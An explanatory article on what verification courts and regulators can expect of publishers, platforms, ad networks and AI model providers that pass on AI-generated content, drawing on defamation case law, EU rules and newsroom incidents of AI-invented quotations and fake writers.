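# Reasonable verification of AI-generated content by publishers, ad networks and AI model providers

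## What intermediaries check, and the standards they can be held to

Reasonable verification is the checking that courts, regulators and the public can fairly expect from an organisation that passes AI-generated material on to other people. Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and video on request. They sometimes state falsehoods as fact, which engineers call hallucination, and people also use them to deceive, for instance by inventing a journalist. Four different kinds of business act as intermediaries between these systems and the public: AI model providers, which offer generative systems to users; news publishers; online platforms, which host or republish what others have made; and ad networks, which sell advertising space and deliver advertisements to it. Lawyers, editors and regulators disagree about how much checking each of them owes.

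### One false claim in four hands

In October 2023 BNN Breaking, a news website based in Hong Kong, ran a story about an Irish broadcaster facing trial for alleged sexual misconduct. The story appeared with a photograph of Dave Fanning, an Irish DJ and talk-show host who was not the broadcaster on trial. A court order barred the press from naming the real defendant. *The life, death and rebirth of an AI-generated news outlet* (The New York Times, 2024) reported that BNN had used an AI tool to paraphrase another outlet's article. The tool had presumably added a generic picture of a "prominent Irish broadcaster". MSN, Microsoft's web portal, allegedly republished the story the same day, according to The Journal, an Irish news site. The story was on the default homepage for some hours for anyone in Ireland who used Microsoft's Edge browser.

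The provider of an AI tool decides how the tool works, which outputs it blocks and what warnings users see, but it does not choose the article that a user pastes in. The legal scholar Feng points out in *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs* that particular harmful outputs are hard to foresee when a system is built for almost any task, and that nobody can readily tell from its internal workings why it produced one. A company that runs a chatbot can filter its outputs, whereas a company that sells the underlying model to other businesses, or releases it for anyone to use, has far less control over any single answer. Providers generally earn from subscriptions and usage fees, whether the output is true or false. At BNN, the roles of publisher and provider were blurred. Former employees said the tool was ePiphany AI, and BNN's founder, Gurbaksh Chahal, described himself as the founder of ePiphany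 AI too.

BNN, as the publisher, had both the original article and the paraphrase, and it decided whether to publish. At first its staff checked the tool's output for errors. Then the tool began producing hundreds and even thousands of stories a day, far more than the staff could read, and Chahal told one staff member to concentrate on stories with many readers, such as those that MSN republished. BNN's income came from advertising, so it could earn more by publishing more stories, while checking them added to its costs.

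MSN received a finished story and could not directly see how BNN had made it. Microsoft could still have checked BNN's record, which showed individual journalists publishing lengthy articles as often as several times a minute. It also controlled which outlets it licensed, which stories it promoted and how fast it took them down, and it shared advertising revenue with the outlets. Most platforms are less closely involved with their material because they carry posts from almost anyone. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined 40 social media platforms in *Governance of AI-Generated Content* and found that just over two-thirds explicitly describe how they govern AI-generated material. The platforms' measures include removing posts that break existing rules, labelling AI material and restricting the money that users can make from it.

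The ad network has the least to do with the words on the page. Automated auctions match advertisements to space on websites, often without anyone looking at either, and the network takes a share of the price. It can control which sites and advertisers it accepts. In a case like Fanning's, its money supports the page that carries the falsehood. In other cases, the advertisement itself is the falsehood, and the network can ask questions about the advertiser, its paying customer, before delivering anything.

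Fanning sued BNN and Microsoft for defamation in Ireland's High Court. Suing both makes sense, since BNN was best placed to catch the mistake and Microsoft had shown it to a national audience.

### Truth, origin and identity

People use "verification" for three separate questions. The first is whether a statement is true, the second is whether AI made or altered the material, and the third is who supplied the material and whether the people whose names, faces or voices appear in it agreed to their use. Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others, as several incidents show in *AI in journalism*, a running list kept by the trade publication Press Gazette (Tobitt, 2026).

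In August 2026 The Wall Street Journal defended an opinion piece that the hedge fund billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller had written with AI. A detector, software that estimates from the material itself whether AI made it, had rated the text as entirely AI-generated. Druckenmiller denied that AI had written all of it but happily admitted using it. The Journal's opinion editor replied that nobody could doubt the piece was Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. Nobody questioned who the author was, even though AI had produced at least part of the text.

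A month later, Science magazine removed an article about heartbeats and the brain after learning that the author had impersonated a real freelance journalist, Caroline Williams, and had seemingly used AI. The editors had found no specific errors in the story, although two of its quotations came from other writers' published work.

Content from a known supplier can also be false. In May 2026, several British newspapers and the New York Post reported that Thai policemen had gone undercover in drag. Their source was a picture on a real police station's Facebook page, but someone had used AI to add the costumes. An editor who confirmed only that the police had posted the picture would still have published the false story.

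Content can also be false without AI. In 1969 the magazine *American Opinion* printed a real photograph of a Chicago lawyer, Elmer Gertz, with a caption that tied him to a "Red Guild" and accused him of harassing a policeman. The article wrongly called him a Leninist. A perfect AI detector would have passed that photograph. If Fanning's picture was an ordinary press photograph, as it appears to have been, a detector would have passed it too, because the falsehood came from pairing the picture with the story.

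Intermediaries check truth, origin and identity in different ways. Checking truth means going back to a speech, a document or a witness. To check origin, they can use detectors, which make errors, or provenance marks (metadata, signed records or hidden watermarks that show how a file was made). They can often check identity by more ordinary means. Science had dealt with the false Williams only by email, and its news editor said that editors would now need to speak to writers by phone and video. The Mississippi Free Press became suspicious of an invented columnist when an invoice arrived in a different name. A rule that only tells intermediaries to "verify AI content" does not specify which of these checks they must make. Defamation law, the main source of the standards below, is chiefly concerned with truth.

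### From strict liability to actual malice

Legal standards differ in what an injured person must prove about the intermediary's conduct, as one error can illustrate. On 14 April 2026 The New York Times published an article that quoted Pierre Poilievre, Canada's opposition leader, calling members of his party who had joined the government "turncoats" and telling them to resign. Poilievre had not said this. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. According to The Walrus' *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (2026), a reader told the reporter on the social network Bluesky on 15 April that she could not find the line in Poilievre's March speeches, and the paper corrected it on 1 May. By then the quotation had also appeared in print, on page A7, as the blog Pixel Envy noted. Suppose the invented quotation had damaged Poilievre's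 reputation and he had sued.

Strict liability makes an intermediary responsible for harm regardless of how much care it took. The Times would be liable from the moment of publication, and evidence about its editing would be irrelevant. A publisher that did check its content would be liable too. For example, *Erroneous AI* (2026), a column in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes an article that The Sacramento Bee produced with an AI rewriting tool. The reporters behind the original story reviewed the new version, as company policy required, but missed a sentence that confused the experiences of different women.

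American law does not allow this standard for false statements by the press. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), the case that arose from the *American Opinion* article, the U.S. Supreme Court held that states may not impose liability without fault on a publisher or broadcaster that defames a private individual. The European Union imposes strict liability for defective products and has extended it to software, including AI. But as Feng explains, it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not harm to reputation.

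Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, meaning the care that a sensible organisation would take in the same position. *Gertz* allows American states to apply this standard when the injured person is a private individual, though someone who proves only negligence can recover only for actual injury. German courts apply a similar test to companies that host other people's posts, and require only measures that are technically feasible and economically reasonable. What counts as reasonable therefore changes as technology develops and checks become cheaper. In the Poilievre case, an unpaid reader carried out the missing check within about a day, which gives some idea of the effort it required. The newspaper conceded in its own note that the reporter "should have checked the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned", which is very close to an admission of negligence in everyday language.

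If intermediaries were liable only after notice, they would not have to look for falsehoods until they received a complaint or other message about specific harmful material. The relevant period would then be the sixteen days from 15 April to 1 May. A court would have to decide whether a reply to a reporter's social media post counts as notice to the newspaper, and how long a correction may reasonably take. Newspapers do not have this protection. Chaudhry, in *AI and digital governance*, attributes the difference between newspapers and hosts to editorial control, since a newspaper selects what it prints. EU law protects a host that does not know about illegal material or removes it on learning of it, and US law gives hosts a broader immunity. Feng would also make knowledge the starting point for the liability of companies that run AI systems, but would add a duty to monitor higher-risk applications.

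Actual malice is the hardest standard for an injured person to meet. The U.S. Supreme Court established it in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), which held that a public official suing over a false statement about official conduct must prove that the defendant knew it was false or acted with reckless disregard of whether it was. Spite is irrelevant, despite the standard's name. The Court later applied the standard to public figures too. *Sullivan* concerned a paid advertisement, and the Court held that payment did not remove the words' constitutional protection. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), recklessness means that the defendant seriously doubted the statement and published it anyway. A failure to investigate is not enough by itself.

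Poilievre, as a party leader, would very probably lose under this standard if the reporter simply believed the tool. His one remaining argument would come from the *St. Amant* opinion (reproduced by FindLaw), which allows a finding of recklessness where there were "obvious reasons to doubt the veracity of the informant". He could reasonably argue that an AI tool is such an informant now that newsrooms know about hallucination, but the 1968 opinion could not have addressed that question.

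The ordering from strict to lenient is only rough. A host that receives a complaint, honestly disbelieves it and leaves the material up could be liable under a notice rule but not under the actual malice standard. The rules also depend on different facts. The standard in American defamation law depends on whether the injured person is a public figure, while the notice rule depends on what sort of service the intermediary runs.

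### Good faith and reasonable care

An organisation acts in good faith when its beliefs and purpose are honest. It can easily do so without taking reasonable care, which others judge from outside by what it did.

In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article because it contained invented quotations attributed to a software engineer, Scott Shambaugh. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) gives the account of the reporter, Benj Edwards, who covered AI for the site. He was in bed with a fever and wanted a tool to extract exact passages from Shambaugh's blog. When it refused, he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with paraphrases that he mistook for Shambaugh's words. He asked the site to withdraw the story once he realised the mistake. By this account Edwards did not intend to deceive anyone, but he failed to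 compare the quotations with the blog, a check that would have taken a few minutes and that the site's standards required.

Other cases are harder to judge. The Port St Joe Star, a Florida weekly, printed a column by a writer who appears not to exist, and whom OpenAI linked to an influence operation run from Iran. Its publisher told The Washington Post that he had not checked the author's identity because the column came from a small think tank that regularly sent him material. Many sensible editors of small papers would do the same. Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, accepted an article from another apparently invented writer partly because other outlets had already published him. According to Tobitt, its editor later called this a "trust cascade in which publication itself becomes a credential" and regretted not verifying the writer's identity more thoroughly. Both editors seem to have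 been honest. Whether they were careless depends on how far a publisher may rely on someone else's checks, and in the Policy Options case several outlets may have been relying on one another's.

The distinction can decide a lawsuit. The managing editor of *American Opinion* made no effort to verify the charges against Gertz. He said he had relied on the author's reputation and the accuracy of earlier contributions, and the lower courts found no actual malice. That finding would have ended the case if Gertz had been a public figure. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Gertz was a private individual and that the editor might owe him more than an honest belief that the charges were true, so it sent the case back.

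Under *St. Amant*, courts do not have to accept a publisher's word that it believed a story. The judge or jury decides whether it acted in good faith, and a claim of good faith is unlikely to persuade them if the publisher made the story up, relied wholly on an unverified anonymous phone call, or published something wildly improbable. Any test of belief is hard to apply to automated publishing. If nobody at BNN read the Fanning story before it went out, nobody there believed or doubted it, and a court could judge only the decision to publish it unread.

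### Four views of the proper standard

Four views compete over what intermediaries should have to do:

- Professional practice sets the standard, so an intermediary has done enough when it makes the checks that competent members of its trade make.
- The duty to check begins with a complaint, because nobody can inspect everything that passes through a large service.
- Publishers must check before publication, because a correction rarely reaches everyone who saw the error.
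- Care should depend on cost and risk, with more checking where the likely harm is large and the check is cheap.

The disagreement is partly about values and partly about facts. It covers how reliably detectors identify AI-generated material, what provenance marks and platform labels can establish, whether it is enough for AI model providers to use warnings and safeguards, what ad networks can find out about advertisers and their ads, and how intermediaries change their behaviour under each standard.

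## The view that professional practice sets the standard

Supporters of this view would judge an intermediary by the checks that competent members of its trade make. Journalism is the best-developed example. Reporters and editors have long had routines for confirming a quotation or an accusation, and judges in several countries have had to decide how much weight to give those routines when a story turns out to be false.

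The main argument for deferring to professional practice is that editors know which mistakes are common, which checks catch them and how long each check takes. A juror hears about one story, after it has proved false, and in hindsight the phone call that nobody made nearly always looks easy. The editor may have had forty stories that day, each with dozens of checkable statements. A publisher can also learn from professional practice, before it publishes, what it must do, in more detail than a statute is likely to give. For instance, reporters compare quotations with recordings and put accusations to the people accused. If juries could demand new checks after the event, cautious publishers would hold back true stories that they could not be sure of defending.

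Competent practice can be much stricter than average practice, so an editor cannot excuse a careless story just by showing that rivals are careless too. American courts accept most of this argument, but they make the final decision on what the standard requires.

### Newsroom custom in American courts

Defamation claims by private individuals usually start from section 580B of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American common law that the American Law Institute published in 1977. The section makes a publisher that defames a private person liable if it knew that the statement was false and defamatory, recklessly disregarded the question, or negligently failed to find out. Comment g explains negligence for the press. A publisher must take reasonable steps to check that a statement is true before publishing it, using the skill and experience normal in the profession. The profession's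 customs are relevant and largely set the standard, but "custom is not controlling". Newspapers have argued that the comment gives the profession a larger role. In *Kohn v. West Hawaii Today, Inc* (1982), the newspaper relied on it to argue that a private plaintiff needed expert testimony on newsroom standards to prove negligence. Courts would then have depended on journalists to describe the standard for judging the press.

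The defence for reprinting a news agency's story best illustrates how far courts will defer to professional practice. In *Appleby v. Daily Hampshire Gazette* (1985), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts heard a case brought by Kenneth Appleby, who had filed about 94 separate actions over reports of a police search of his home. An informant had told the police that Appleby had buried a murder victim there, but they dug up the property and found no bodies. Four newspapers had reprinted dispatches from the Associated Press (AP) and United Press International, or restated them in their own articles. The newspapers swore that both agencies had excellent reputations for accuracy, that they customarily reprinted agency stories without checking them, and that checking would usually be impractical.

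The court ruled that, in ordinary circumstances, no jury could reasonably find it negligent to publish a dispatch without checking it. It relied partly on custom, but also reasoned that checking every dispatch would take time and money and would probably force smaller papers to cover only local events. Appleby answered that these papers were all fairly close to the house and could easily have checked. The court was not persuaded, because some local stories are very expensive to verify, while a remote one can be checked with a single long-distance call, and an editor could rarely be sure that a court would later agree about which stories were easy to check.

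*Layne v. Tribune Co.* (1933), a Florida case quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Everything Old Is New Again, Part MDCCCXI* (2025), established the defence before *Appleby*. It protected newspapers that reprinted an apparently authentic dispatch from a recognised and reliable source. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, in *Newspaper escapes liability over wire service story*, describes a Michigan ruling that based the defence on newspaper custom and the ordinary reasonable-person test. According to the Digital Media Law Project's *Wire Service Defense*, the defence applies only if the agency is reputable, the publisher does not know that the story is false, nothing in the story itself gives reason to doubt it, and the publisher does not substantially change it. *Appleby* also excludes publishers that knew, or should have known, of outside facts that cast doubt on the story.

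The protection therefore depends on the source's record. In *Khawar v. Globe International* (1998), the California Supreme Court upheld findings of both negligence and actual malice against a tabloid that had reported a book's false claim that a journalist had assassinated a politician. Like the Massachusetts newspapers, the tabloid was repeating published material, but its source was a book making an extraordinary accusation rather than an agency on which the whole industry relies.

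### Failing to check and avoiding the truth

The trade's routines matter much less when the plaintiff is a public official or public figure, who must prove actual malice. The facts of *St. Amant v. Thompson* show how much carelessness that standard tolerates. In a televised speech in Louisiana in 1962, St. Amant, a candidate for office, read out a union member's claim that money had passed from a union boss to a deputy sheriff. He had no personal knowledge of this and did not ask the people in the union office who might have known. The U.S. Supreme Court still ruled for him because there was no evidence that he doubted the claim. He had known the union member for about eight months and had verified other parts of his information, and the union member had sworn to his answers in front of reporters.

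The Court admitted that critics might say a test based on the publisher's actual doubts "puts a premium on ignorance", since a publisher that never looks never acquires doubts. It accepted that drawback so that people would not censor themselves when discussing public officials. Justice Fortas, dissenting, wanted a rule much closer to professional practice. He thought St. Amant had a duty to check a serious accusation of crime, and that an honest check would have protected him even if the accusation was false.

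Twenty-one years later, the U.S. Supreme Court partly closed that loophole in *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989). Shortly before an election in Ohio, a newspaper had published a woman's claims that a candidate for judge had promised jobs and other favours and had planned to frighten the sitting judge into resigning. The candidate and five other witnesses had denied her claims before publication. Nobody at the newspaper had listened to tapes it held of an interview that bore on her credibility, or tried to interview another woman whom the staff knew to be a key witness. The jury did not believe the newspaper's explanations. The Court repeated that failure to investigate does not by itself prove actual malice, but said that "the purposeful avoidance of the truth is in a different category". It compared the case with *Curtis Publishing Co. v. Butts* (1967), in which a magazine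 had not looked at the film of a football game before accusing a college athletic director of fixing it.

A skipped check can therefore matter even under the most lenient standard. It matters a great deal if the publisher had been warned and could easily have found the answer, but little if the publisher had no reason to be suspicious.

### Public interest defences in England and Canada

English and Canadian law both put the burden on the publisher. In England and Wales, section 4 of the Defamation Act 2013 protects a publisher that can show that the statement was on a matter of public interest and that the publisher reasonably believed publishing it was in the public interest. The Act requires courts to make appropriate allowance for editorial judgement, which gives deference to the profession a statutory basis. Section 4 replaced the defence from *Reynolds v Times Newspapers* (1999), in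 which Lord Nicholls listed ten considerations, including the steps taken to verify the story and whether the newspaper had asked the claimant for comment. The UK Supreme Court warned in *Serafin v Malkiewicz* (2020) that judges should not use the list as a checklist, although its items can still be relevant.

Canada's Supreme Court created a similar defence in *Grant v. Torstar* (2009), after the Toronto Star reported a neighbour's suspicion that a businessman had used political influence to get a golf course approved. The publisher must show that the subject was of public interest and that it tried diligently to verify the allegation. Courts weigh the seriousness of the allegation, the public importance and urgency of the subject, the status and reliability of the source, and whether the publisher sought the other side of the story and reported it accurately. They also consider whether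 including the statement was justifiable, and whether the public interest lay in the fact that it was made rather than in its truth. Anyone who publishes can use the defence, including bloggers. The court described established journalistic standards as a useful guide for judging all publishers, and expected those standards to change with new media.

The Canadian test is probably the most useful version of this view for AI-generated material, because it draws its criteria from good journalism but has a judge apply them. A publisher has to explain how it handled the particular source and accusation. Showing that other newsrooms do the same would help but would not be enough.

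### AI tools and unknown writers as sources

Newsrooms have themselves decided not to trust AI tools very far. In its August 2023 standards on generative AI, the AP tells its journalists to treat any output from such a tool as unvetted source material and to apply the agency's normal sourcing rules to it. It also asks them to take care that material from elsewhere contains no AI-generated content. The Guardian's 2023 principles allow significant AI-generated elements in a piece only with human oversight, a specific benefit and a senior editor's explicit permission. Wired went further that year and said it would not publish AI-written text unless the AI origin was the point of the story.

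The newspapers in *Appleby* succeeded because they could swear that their whole industry regarded the agencies as accurate. A newspaper could not easily swear the same of a chatbot, because the AP, one of those agencies, tells its own staff to treat chatbot output like an unchecked tip. A newspaper that reprints an AP dispatch containing an AI error would probably keep its protection, since it relied on the agency and had no reason to know how the agency produced the dispatch. The agency would have to defend itself, and the Massachusetts court said expressly that its ruling did not affect Appleby's claims against the agencies.

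AI rewriting is harder to fit into this view. Under *Appleby*, an accurate restatement of a dispatch gets the same protection as a verbatim copy, so a newspaper could presumably use software to shorten a dispatch and remain protected. It would lose that protection if the software changed the meaning, as BNN's tool presumably did by adding Dave Fanning's photograph.

An unknown freelancer falls between St. Amant's informant and an anonymous telephone caller. St. Amant had met his informant and tested some of what he said, while an editor who has only exchanged emails with a writer has done neither. If the victim is a public figure, an editor who honestly believed the writer would usually still win. A private individual would have a much better chance of winning against the editor, especially if the editor had overlooked a warning sign such as an invoice in another name. The Canadian factors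 include the source's status and reliability, which are hard to assess until the editor knows who the source is.

### The checks that newsrooms skipped

In several failures in 2025 and 2026, people skipped checks that journalists already regarded as routine. On 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times distributed a summer supplement that recommended fifteen books. Ten of them did not exist, although the list credited them to real authors, including Isabel Allende. A freelancer, Marco Buscaglia, had used AI to prepare the list for King Features, a syndicate that sells ready-made material to newspapers. He told the news site 404 Media that he normally checked such material but had not done so this time. Looking up the fifteen titles in a library catalogue or on a bookseller's website would have taken perhaps half an hour.

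The Sun-Times said at first that its newsroom had neither produced nor approved the supplement. The statement was honest, but the arrangement it described was the problem. A newspaper can reasonably leave checking to a supplier that does it, which is the basis of the news agency defence. Here the freelancer did not check, and neither the syndicate nor the newspaper caught the invented titles. Editors who want to rely on a syndicate as they rely on the AP need some reason to think it checks its content as the AP does.

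In August 2025 Press Gazette reported that Wired and Business Insider were among several publications that had removed articles by "Margaux Blanchard", a freelancer who seems to have been invented. Wired had published a feature under that name about couples who married inside the video game Minecraft. Wired said the story had not been properly fact-checked or given a final read by a senior editor. The writer also could not supply the details that Wired's payment system required and had asked for PayPal or a cheque instead. A fact-checker would have tried to reach the people named in the story, which might have taken a few hours, and a video call with the writer would have taken ten minutes. Jacob Furedi, the editor of a new magazine called Dispatch, made inquiries when "Blanchard" offered him a story about a secretive former mining town in Colorado. He found no evidence that the town existed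 and did not publish the story.

Wired's rule against AI-written text did not prevent this, because the rule could only work once an editor suspected that AI had written something. Ordinary checks on facts and identity would have caught the story even if no one had suspected AI.

The invented quotations at Ars Technica and The New York Times are simpler cases. Either reporter could have caught the error quickly by checking the words against their source, which is one of the most basic rules of journalism. These cases favour the professional view because a court applying existing practice would find both newsrooms at fault without needing a new rule about AI.

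Errors like these rarely reach a court. An imaginary novel or wedding damages nobody's reputation, so nobody has grounds to sue for defamation. Publishers have mostly dealt with the errors through corrections, withdrawn articles and dismissals. Professional discipline therefore matters more, but it is uneven. Ars Technica dismissed its reporter, whereas an outlet like BNN had no professional reputation that would have pushed it to act.

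### The European Union's editorial exemption

In the EU, editorial review can exempt a publisher from labelling AI-generated text. Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. Under it, anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or alter text must disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. A publisher is exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The exemption covers only text, so a newspaper that publishes a deepfake photograph cannot rely on its editors' approval to omit the label.

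The European Commission (2026) published guidelines on 20 July 2026 that explain what it accepts as review. At least one person with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. If a publisher relies on editorial control instead, an editor must have real authority to approve, change or reject the text based on its substance. It is not enough to correct the spelling, have an editorial policy, approve an article at a glance, or have one AI system review another's work. If someone uses AI to make a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies. The publisher should also make it easy to find the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility.

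Under the guidelines, for example, a newspaper can use an AI-generated summary of an article without a label if the responsible editor has exercised control over it. A website that posts AI-generated articles about EU policy without deliberate review must label them. A translation needs no label if a person has reviewed it. The rule doesn't apply to a news summary that a chatbot gives to one user, because nobody has published it.

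Much of the Commission's approach follows the professional view. Publishers may cite their profession's standards to show that they meet the conditions, and media companies may rely on their existing editorial processes. But the Commission has also set a minimum that newsrooms cannot lower through their own customs. BNN's unread stories plainly would not qualify, but The Sacramento Bee's AI-rewritten article probably would, despite its error, because reporters had reviewed it.

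The exemption only removes the duty to label. A reviewed article that defames someone is still defamatory, and a publisher that does not want to review its articles can label them instead. The guidelines were slow to take full effect. In July the European Commission had approved only their content and said that they would apply after formal adoption, once all the language versions were ready. The Commission's web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes them as adopted and offers them in most EU languages.

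### A profession with a precise check

Lawyers have a much more exact duty than journalists. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, then stood by the decisions when their existence was questioned. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court fined another lawyer $10,000 over an opening brief in which 21 of the 23 case quotations were false. The court said no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not personally read and verified. A lawyer can do that by looking up each case in a database. Journalists can check quotations and book titles just as exactly, but not an anonymous source's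 account of a private meeting, so their general standard has to be looser.

### Can a whole trade be careless?

The classic objection to this view comes from *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. In March 1928 two tugs, the Hooper and the Montrose, were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank one barge from each tow. Radio forecasts had predicted worsening weather, and four other tows had taken shelter behind a breakwater in Delaware. The two tugs missed the forecasts because the only radios on board belonged to the crew and were not working. The tugs' owner argued in effect that tug companies did not generally supply radios, but the court held the owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that common practice is usually good evidence of prudence but never sets the standard for it, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged",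 and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

Defenders of custom reply that Hand had the facts wrong. Hemel notes in *Tort Law as a Public Good* (2016) that at least 90% of the tugs on the east coast had radios at the time. The legal scholar Richard Epstein, who traced the history of custom in *The Path to the T. J. Hooper* (1992), dismissed the opinion as a "populist manifesto". If Epstein is right about the facts, the Hooper's owner had lagged, not the trade, and a court that followed custom would have reached the same result.

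This reply weakens the case as an example, but Hand's principle does not depend on how many tugs had radios. Hemel defends it on economic grounds even where the injured person had a contract with the careless one, as the barge owner had with the tugs' owner. The principle seems even stronger for journalism, because a barge owner can ask about radios and hire a different tug, while someone a newspaper defames usually has no dealings with it beforehand and no influence over how much it spends on checking. Newsroom custom reflects what readers and advertisers will pay for, and they do not bear most of the harm when a story about someone else is wrong.

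Medicine has been the main exception to the rule that following custom is only evidence of reasonable care. Open Casebook's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence* explains that professional custom sets the standard for doctors but not in most other fields. That exception is weakening. UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* notes that in 2024 the American Law Institute adopted a "reasonable physician" test, which customary practice informs but does not determine. Journalists have a weaker claim to such deference than doctors, because doctors need a licence and years of common training, while anyone can start a news website.

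The recent failures suggest that the objection applies to checking writers' identities, where the trade had probably lagged, but not to checking quotations, where reporters ignored a rule that everyone knew. Many editors were used to commissioning work from strangers by email, which was reasonable when a plausible feature took days to produce but is much less so now that a chatbot can write one in a minute. Some editors have changed their practice, as Science did when it decided to speak to writers by phone and video. Hand dealt with the same situation, in which only some members of a trade had adopted a precaution, and said that those members were right. An editor at a small weekly could reasonably object if courts expected it to have a fact-checking department like a national magazine's, but the objection is weak for a precaution as simple as a phone call.

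Following newsroom practice is therefore strong evidence of reasonable care, and the practice already provides the right check for most AI errors. But following it should not protect a publisher when the practice developed before AI and an inexpensive precaution is now available.

The professional view works less well for platforms, ad networks and AI model providers, which are much newer than newspapers and whose practices are still changing quickly. An injured person may be unable to prove a departure from normal practice because no practice is settled yet. This was one reason the plaintiff lost in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case about ChatGPT. In a young trade, the standard can therefore protect companies because nobody has yet worked out what a competent one would do.

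## The view that the duty to check begins with a complaint

On this view, an intermediary has to investigate only after somebody complains that content is false, and has to act only if the complaint is right. Courts can apply this rule to a new trade as easily as to an old one, because it doesn't depend on a settled professional practice.

The argument depends partly on the number of posts. Suppose users add ten million posts a day to a platform and a person needs one minute to judge each post. The platform would need almost 21,000 people working eight-hour days, and most of them would be guessing, because nobody can find out in a minute whether a stranger took a bribe. If one post in 100,000 draws a complaint, the platform receives 100 complaints a day, and thirteen people could spend about an hour on each. A complaint also gives the platform information it lacks, because it identifies the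 post and comes from someone who usually knows the facts, such as whether he has a criminal record.

Notice also makes fault easier to judge. An honest company may not know that it is carrying a particular lie, but it loses that excuse once it receives a complaint.

### Section 230 and immunity after notice

American law gives hosts more protection than this argument supports. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. As Chaudhry explains, it also protects services that voluntarily remove material in good faith.

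The leading case on complaints is *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), decided by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court. An anonymous user posted messages on America Online (AOL) advertising T-shirts with offensive slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing, and gave Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the messages, received many abusive calls, including death threats. He complained to AOL and later sued it for removing the messages too slowly. The court held that Section 230 barred the claim even though AOL knew about the messages. It reasoned that if notice created liability, a service would have to investigate every complaint quickly and decide whether the post was defamatory. Deleting the post would always be safer, and anyone who disliked a post could threaten the service by complaining.

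The immunity has exceptions, notably for copyright, where a separate statute protects hosts only if they respond to notices from copyright owners. It also covers only content that other people provide. The legal scholar John Goldberg, reviewing work by Eugene Volokh for Jotwell, agrees with Volokh that Section 230 will typically not help AI companies. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* explains that if the output is the company's own product, the company in effect becomes the "speaker". An American platform can therefore usually ignore a complaint about a defamatory post that a user wrote with AI, but a company probably cannot ignore a complaint about the same statement if its own chatbot produces it.

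### The European Union's rule for hosts

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, is much closer to the complaint-based view. Article 6 protects hosts that do not know about illegal material or that remove it promptly once they find out. If a host faces a claim for damages, it can also lose this protection by knowing of facts that made the illegality apparent. Article 8 forbids any general duty to monitor what users store or to actively look for signs of illegal activity.

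Article 16 requires hosts to provide an easy electronic way to report material. A report counts as knowledge only if a diligent host could tell from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the material is illegal. A vague message that a post is "lies" would rarely be enough, but a link to the post and a court record that contradicts it might well be.

The Digital Services Act cannot guarantee that anyone will consider a report carefully. According to LG München I (2025), a user of a social network reported an account for impersonating him one morning in May 2025. The network replied 30 minutes later that it had found no violation, and gave the same answer four days later when he appealed. Victims can also go to court. In OLG München's *Erfolgreicher Eilantrag gegen Hostprovider wegen eines Fakeprofils* (2026), which concerned a successful urgent application against a host, the court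 held that a fake profile can violate a person's rights to their name and image, and that the Act does not prevent German courts from ordering a network to act after a suitable complaint.

### How clear a complaint must be

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) set a higher threshold for search engines. In BGH (2018, VI ZR 489/16), two people in the IT trade sued Google because its search results linked to web pages that insulted them. The court held that a search engine must act only after it receives specific notice of a violation that is obvious and recognisable at first glance. Its examples included calls for violence, child pornography, an obvious confusion of one person with another, and material already subject to a final judgment against its author. Dave Fanning's photograph on a story about another man's trial might well count as an obvious confusion.

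The court gave search engines a lighter duty than hosts because a search engine usually has no relationship with the people who write the pages and so cannot ask them for their side of the story. A search engine that feared liability would tend to remove any page that somebody disputed, including the parts that nobody had complained about. The claimants lost because the insults, though harsh, related to a real argument about their role in an internet forum. The court also refused to order a filter for the disputed word combinations, since Google had never received notice of an obvious violation.

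The BGH has since narrowed the 2018 rule. Berater-Magazin (2020) reports that the BGH dropped the requirement of an obvious violation for claims under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, because courts must weigh the rights of both sides equally. In a second case, the BGH asked the EU's Court of Justice for guidance. That court ruled in December 2022 that people who want a search engine to remove a link because the page is false must supply evidence that the page is manifestly inaccurate, and that the search engine does not have to investigate the facts itself. A complainant therefore still needs a fairly clear case, but can attach proof to make it clear.

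### The duty to find copies

If every copy needs its own complaint, the victim has to watch the platform indefinitely, because the person who posted a deepfake (an AI-made video, image or recording that would pass as real) can upload it again in seconds. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice allowed national courts to order a host to remove identical and equivalent copies of a post that a court has found illegal. To respect the ban on general monitoring, it limited equivalent copies to those the host can find without making a fresh judgement, for instance with automated search tools.

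The Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt has gone further by requiring checks without a prior court order. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, backed the politician Renate Künast's claim against Meta, Facebook's owner, over an invented quotation. The court held that after a single report Meta must, on request, find and delete similar illegal posts, because only the platform can find them effectively (HateAid, 2024).

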